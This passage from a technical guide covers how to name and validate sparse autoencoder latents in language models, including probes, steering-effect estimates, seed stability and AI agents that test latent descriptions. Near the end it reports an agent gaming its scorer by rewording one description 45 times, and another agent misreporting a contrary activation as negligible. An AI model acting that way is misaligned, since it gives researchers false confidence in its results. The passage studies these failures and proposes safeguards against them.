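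The "reasoning" candidates probably belong in this group too. With 1,000 passages in each set, chance alone would give the top-scoring latent a standardized difference of only about 0.2, much smaller than the candidates' differences.

The best protection is to match the two sets on length, source, format and subject before ranking the latents. Testing on a different kind of text also helps. The best latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after Kantamneni's team translated them into French. The latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all, so "the English phrase living room" would have been a better name than "living rooms", which was too broad.

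Sometimes the ranking shows that a latent's description is wrong. One latent separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The dataset's labels can also be wrong. The activations of a latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, but many of the sentences it fired on did look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked a quarter of 1,000 labels in that dataset as wrong.

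### Comparing the winner with a simple probe

Even a top-ranked latent that matches the concept well may be a poor detector of it. A linear probe trained on the same texts is a useful comparison because it can use the whole activation vector.

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained some classifiers on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gap $g_i$ and others, including logistic regression and small neural networks, directly on the activation vectors. They then imitated someone who tries every classifier and keeps the one that works best on validation data. Adding the latent classifiers to the options changed the choice for 14 tasks and slightly lowered the average result. Adding them also didn't help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled. When the test texts were of a different kind from the training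 texts, logistic regression on the vectors often did better than the latent classifiers.

How often the latent classifiers beat the probes depended on the strength of the probes. When the classifiers could use every token in a text, they beat last-token probes on 19.6 percent of the datasets tested. That fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers also let the probes combine tokens.

One argument for latents is that a ranking of them can show several separate differences between the texts, whereas a probe finds only one direction. Kantamneni's team noticed the punctuation problem this way, but they also found it by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, where it responded most to punctuation. When naming a latent, it makes sense to report the probe's AUC next to the latent's. If the latent scores 0.82 and the probe 0.97, the activation vector contains a lot of information about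 the concept that the latent misses, and calling that latent "the latent for X" is an exaggeration.

### What a ranking implies about interventions

People often rank latents by how they fire and then steer the model with the top-ranked ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no score based only on activations and outputs on ordinary text can, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Two models could give the same output for every activation vector that occurs on ordinary text but respond differently when an edit moves the vector in a new direction. For example, suppose a model's state has two numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and its output is the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect.

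With access to the model's weights, researchers can calculate the missing information. If $F(h)$ is the output for activation vector $h$, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and $\Delta(h)$ is the edit, the first-order effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ gives how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number of the vector, and calculating it takes one backward pass per prompt.

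Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents for eleven tasks in four models, partly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and measured the latents' effects on 1,755 other prompts. When they set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases with any effect, while a linear probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below half partly because it reads only the last token, where many of the latents never fire, and a prediction of no change counts as wrong. For latents selected by a statistical importance test, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 3 to 5 percent of the size the probe's coefficient implied.

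Latents chosen by $\alpha$ also had larger effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation. This is expected, since $\alpha$ estimates the effect, but it means the two rankings pick different latents. The estimate works best for small edits. At five times a latent's maximum activation, it was off by more than half the estimated effect for most latents. Steering at ten times the maximum, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, therefore needs a direct test.

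### Different seeds

A selected latent that passes these tests still comes from one autoencoder. Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different set of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

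The autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. The older type of autoencoder, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable than TopK.

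Latents that recurred had better descriptions on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, well above the average of 0.72, but its similarity to its partner in the second autoencoder was only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The smaller dictionary and the different model and layer probably explain part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures. Removing latents that nearly always recur damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many latents that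 almost never do. The unstable latents were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of their descriptions and 11 percent of those for stable latents.

Latents that differ from one training run to the next can still occupy the same region of activation space. Suppose one run learns three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No latent from one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent from the other, so none recurs under the 0.7 rule, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable latents differed between runs but lay in much the same region each time. A name for any one of these latents is therefore doubtful, although the region as a whole may represent something.

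### Different sizes and scoring runs

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, and 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one. One of these fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts is only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so they carry information it had missed. Adding latents that did have a close match usually made the reconstructions worse, because they then included the same information twice.

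A latent in a large dictionary can also represent a combination of simpler features. If a model represents three colors and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every colored shape, with two firing at a time. With room for nine, an autoencoder can learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to fire. To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with about 49,000 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these lists of parts are incomplete. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every task and that researchers should choose one to suit theirs.

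Scores vary even when the autoencoder stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated their scoring with new random examples from the same corpus. For three of their four scoring methods, the ten best latents in one run overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. Rewording the descriptions mattered much less for detection and simulation, where stable differences between latents accounted for 82 to 93 percent of the variance, compared with only about 25 percent for fuzzing.

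They recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and checking that the lists of top-scoring latents overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. This threshold is very low. With 250 latents, two lists of ten that share just one latent would pass. Anyone who plans to study ten particular latents should want most of them to reappear when the scoring is repeated.

### What recurrence proves

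A latent that recurs with a new seed is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but the number of reruns limits how strong that evidence is. A latent that recurs in four out of four reruns could still have a true recurrence rate as low as 47 percent (the 95 percent lower bound).

A latent that recurs across training runs may still have the wrong name. The runs usually share the language model, the training text and the loss, so any distortion from these will recur too. The latent that fires on punctuation would probably appear with every seed, but it still wouldn't be a detector of AI writing. An autoencoder for a random model may also produce the same single-word detectors each time.

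A latent that doesn't recur may still have an accurate description, as the one for Supreme Court citations shows. But such a latent is weak evidence that the model treats the concept as a unit, because another run divided the same activations differently. Someone who wants to claim that the model represents Supreme Court citations could train a probe for them directly, since the probe doesn't depend on which latents a run learned.

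## Letting AI agents form and test the hypotheses

A person needs a lot of time to propose rival descriptions of each latent, look for counterexamples and revise. Researchers have started to give this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and choose each step based on the results of the last. An ordinary explainer reads a fixed set of examples and writes one description. An agent proposes several descriptions, writes texts that should or shouldn't make the latent fire, reads the activations, revises, and decides when to stop. Gemini followed a similar loop when it wrote counterexamples for the supposed reasoning latents, though its task was to refute one kind of label.

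### One cycle of SAGE

*SAGE*, from November 2025, divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The explainer reads the ten passages on which the latent fires most strongly and writes four hypotheses. Its prompt asks for specific, testable claims, at least one of them about text that should leave the latent at zero.
2. The designer writes a short text to test one of the hypotheses.
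3. The language model under study processes the text, and the autoencoder gives the latent's activation.
4. The analyzer compares the activation with the prediction. It can accept the hypothesis, reject it after repeated failures, or refine it after a partial match. A fourth option, confusingly called "refute", keeps the hypothesis and tries a new text to find out why the prediction failed.
5. Once every hypothesis is accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, the reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence. It can ask for two or three more tests per hypothesis, for up to three rounds, and then writes the final description from the accepted hypotheses.

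For example, Neuronpedia described a latent for the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the latent stayed at zero on both. In the final description, the latent responds to the ending of "can't". Another latent, for Gemma 2 2B, fires on code that keeps parallel processes from interfering with each other, such as a lock in Python or a mutex in C++. SAGE also tried "He turned the lock on the door", which didn't activate it, and the final description excludes the everyday uses of "lock".

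Both cases show the advantage of writing new texts, because the strongest examples of the "can't" latent may well contain no other contraction. But the reviewer's prompt asks for test sentences of only three to ten words. A latent that depends on a long context might never fire on sentences that short, so the agent could reject a correct hypothesis.

### Three agents and their baselines

Two other projects used similar loops. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which writes 12 texts that should make the latent fire and 12 matched controls for each hypothesis. It scores the hypotheses on seven metrics, looks at the weakest ones, and revises. On LessWrong, an online forum, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a third agent with tools for writing test texts, steering the model, saving observations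 and scoring its own descriptions.

| Agent | Latents | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 120, from Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B | Neuronpedia's method, also with GPT-5 | Written texts that activate the latent: 59% against 30%; simulation score: 0.71 against 0.64 |
| InterpAgent | 60 to 1,600 per explainer, from Gemma 2 models | One description by the same explainer | A refined description ranks first for 64% to 83% of latents |
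| LessWrong agent | 27, from Gemma 2 2B | EleutherAI's delphi | Average score: 81.6% against 83.8% |

The figures for *SAGE* are averages over twelve layers with ten latents each. The larger gain is on the test closest to the agent's own loop. In that test, a language model writes sentences from the description, and the latent has to reach half of its highest known activation. Like other tests on newly written text, this one favors narrow descriptions. The simulation score is better evidence because it uses passages withheld from the explainer, and the gain there is modest, only 0.02 for Qwen3-4B. Starting with 15 hypotheses instead of 5 also helped little, raising the simulation score from 0.648 to 0.667.

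InterpAgent's result is weaker than it looks because one baseline description is ranked against up to four refinements. If all five were equally good, a refinement would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. A refinement ranked first for 79 percent of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explainer, 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 latents), and 64 percent with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, then, the baseline did better than chance. Counting first places is a crude measure, since four similar refinements can split the wins between them. Comparing only the final refinement with the baseline would be fairer.

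The ranking uses the same seven metrics as the revisions, and one of them seems to reward the wrong descriptions. As Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define it, the fuzzing metric marks random tokens in a passage where the feature fires, then scores the description higher if a judge agrees that those tokens fit it. An accurate description should usually fail this test, while one that fits any token would pass.

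The LessWrong agent was a response to flaws in delphi's descriptions of latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 descriptions by hand and judged 19 inadequate: seven had the wrong breadth, seven were for latents better described by their effect on the output, two were false and three were hard to read. The agent corrected some of these. For instance, delphi had attributed one latent to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns about television. However, the agent's average score was no better than delphi's, and each method had the best description for 13 of the 27 latents.

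Interpretability researchers also wrote descriptions of the 27 latents, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Their descriptions averaged 67.6 percent and scored highest on one latent. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit the scores, since many have no clean one-sentence description. In one of their examples, though, the low score probably came from the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, failing to apply the human description. That description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. Random passages seldom contain any of these phrases, so the longer description should have scored about as well.

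The LessWrong agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, or $39,000 to $170,000 for a dictionary of 100,000 latents. InterpAgent costs about $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o mini, which is still 34 times as much as a single description. For now it makes sense to use agents on the few latents that a conclusion depends on.

### Finding the latent for a concept

Agents can also work in the other direction, from a concept to a latent. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, job postings and reports of clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the best latent among the 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Before submitting one latent, it could test texts of its own to see which latents fired, or measure particular candidates, for as long as it chose.

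The researchers graded that latent on texts and prompts the agent had never seen, and compared it with a latent chosen by experts. The evaluation texts include hard negatives, such as English sentences about the Portuguese language. The first of three scores compares how prominent the two latents are:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\mathrm{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

$r_f$ is the submitted latent's average rank when all latents are sorted by activation on texts with the concept, and $r_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the same average for the expert latent. The score is 100 when the two are equal. The selectivity score is the AUC for separating texts with the concept from texts without it, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 100. The steering score measures how much raising the latent adds the concept to the model's answers, beyond what the unedited model or a random direction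 of the same length produces. The table shows averages over three runs for five of the agents.

| Chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

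The agents nearly match the experts at finding a latent that fires on the right texts, but their latents steer only about half as well. This fits the earlier evidence that what triggers a latent is a poor guide to its effect. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because their latents kept a fixed steering strength while the researchers limited the agents' latents to strengths that didn't garble too much of the output. A low rank score doesn't always mean a bad choice. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a latent with perfect selectivity that steered slightly better than the experts' latent (88.8 against 85.0). It scored 4 for rank because it fires weakly, which puts it about 49 times as far down the list.

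More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote 39 different texts per task on average and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115. Some of the worst failures happened when agents misread results they already had. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a latent with an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one. It scored 14 overall on that task. GLM-5.2 tested its candidate latent for clinical symptoms on a medical history with no symptoms, got an activation of 70.25, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

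The same agents sometimes reason well. When Opus 5 looked for a latent for cats, one candidate fired at 32.92 on sentences about cats. The agent then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which produced activations of 44.00 and 24.54. The agent concluded that the latent was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it.

### Explainers trained for the task

The feedback can instead be used to train an explainer. *SAEExplainer*, whose descriptions collided less often than Neuronpedia's, starts with a copy of the language model under study. The copy first trains on 10,000 to 40,000 latents, learning to reproduce Neuronpedia's label for each one from its decoder direction. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand other latents. A second model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the latent's highest activation on any of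 the four. Training raises the probability of the best candidate relative to a clearly worse one, and the whole procedure runs twice.

The researchers tested the trained explainer on 300 new latents in each of six layers, two from each of three models. On average, 49 percent of the sentences written from its descriptions strongly activated the latent, compared with 27 percent for the Neuronpedia labels it had learned from and 43 percent for the better of two sets of labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The explainer therefore improved on its training labels, at least on a test that resembles its reward.

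The reward also has a drawback. When the researchers increased the candidates per latent from two to ten, the descriptions got better at producing activating text but worse at matching the latent's effect on the output. They attribute this to a preference for narrower descriptions with higher activations.

Meng and colleagues train their explainer only on filtered Neuronpedia labels, without activation feedback. Their best version, for a layer of Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52 percent of new latents. Agreement reached 81 percent on a set of high-quality labels for latents with low index numbers, which the autoencoder's training favors. Without any training, the figures were about 2 and 3 percent. They point out that agreement doesn't establish correctness, since Neuronpedia's labels can be wrong. The explainer can also disagree with Neuronpedia without being wrong. For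 a latent that Neuronpedia labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it wrote "forever", the word that consistently activates the latent most strongly. Each version comes from a single training run. Once trained, an explainer like this needs little compute to suggest hypotheses for an agent to test.

The post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes a small experiment on 40 latents for Gemma 3 27B. One set of labels came from each latent's five strongest examples. Two other sets came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool by Anthropic that turns an activation vector into text. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for all three sets. The post attributes this to the split, because the test used examples ranked 6 to 15, where the theme of the top five often disappears. For one latent, the top three examples were about selling on the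 website Redbubble, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit.

This anecdote is weak evidence about the label sources. The experiment included no latent with a well-established meaning, so it can't rule out a fault in the scoring. But an agent given these scores as feedback would have revised its descriptions in response to noise.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

An agent that writes its own tests may unintentionally write easy ones. Suppose it believes that a latent responds to negative contractions, but every example it has read contains "can't". If it writes its test sentences in the same style, they will also contain "can't", and the latent will fire every time. If the control sentences are about something unrelated, such as the weather, the latent won't fire on them, and a description that is much too broad will get a perfect score.

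Results can also depend on which texts the agent writes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report several refined hypotheses for a latent that seems to respond to informal French. Two of them are nearly identical, that the latent detects colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The standardized difference between positives and controls was 2.24 for the first and −0.72 for the second, where the controls had higher activations than the texts meant to activate the latent. The wording differs too little to explain this gap, so most of it probably comes from the 24 texts the agent wrote.

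Another risk is that the agent stops too early because it checks its own work. InterpAgent stops when the top description stays the same, its rank has nearly stopped improving, and new controls reveal no more counterexamples. The agent writes those controls, so easy ones end the search sooner. In SAGE, the same model designs the tests and reviews them for gaps, so it may overlook the same things both times. An agent can also stop too late. The LessWrong agent several times reached a correct description partway through, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one.

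That agent also gives the clearest evidence of an agent tuning its descriptions to the scorer. On one latent, it rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of 2 percentage points, without testing further what the latent does. If 45 wordings are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2.2 points above the average. The agent rarely used its steering tool, because knowing a latent's effect on the output doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved its instructions, its descriptions came to resemble delphi's. A simple script that tried several writing strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and delphi.

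### A sealed test, a separate scorer and a log

Someone other than the agent should set aside a sealed test set of firing passages, random passages and hard negatives before the agent starts, and use it once, after the agent has finished. Such a set can catch failures like those Tan and colleagues report, where the latents that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted for Portuguese stayed at zero on a Portuguese passage about rain and fired on an English warranty statement.

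In the LessWrong project, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the descriptions. A scorer from another model family is less likely to share the explainer's biases and mistakes. *SAEExplainer* uses different prompts for training and evaluation to prevent leakage, which helps, but in both cases a language model writes text to activate the latent. The final evaluation should include at least one kind of test that the agent couldn't optimize for, such as predicting the latent's effect on the output.

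The agent should keep a log of every hypothesis, including the texts written to test it, the predicted and measured activations, and the reason for rejecting it if it was rejected. InterpAgent already records much of this. The agent should record each prediction before it sees the activation, and a simple program can then compare the two. A rule that flags any control with a higher activation than a positive text would have caught Opus 5's mistake with Portuguese. The log also shows how many descriptions the agent tried, which matters when judging a small gain. After the agent has finished, someone can score the rejected descriptions on the sealed set as well. If one of them does as well as the winner, the agent's tests haven't distinguished between them, and the latent needs a test on which they predict different results.
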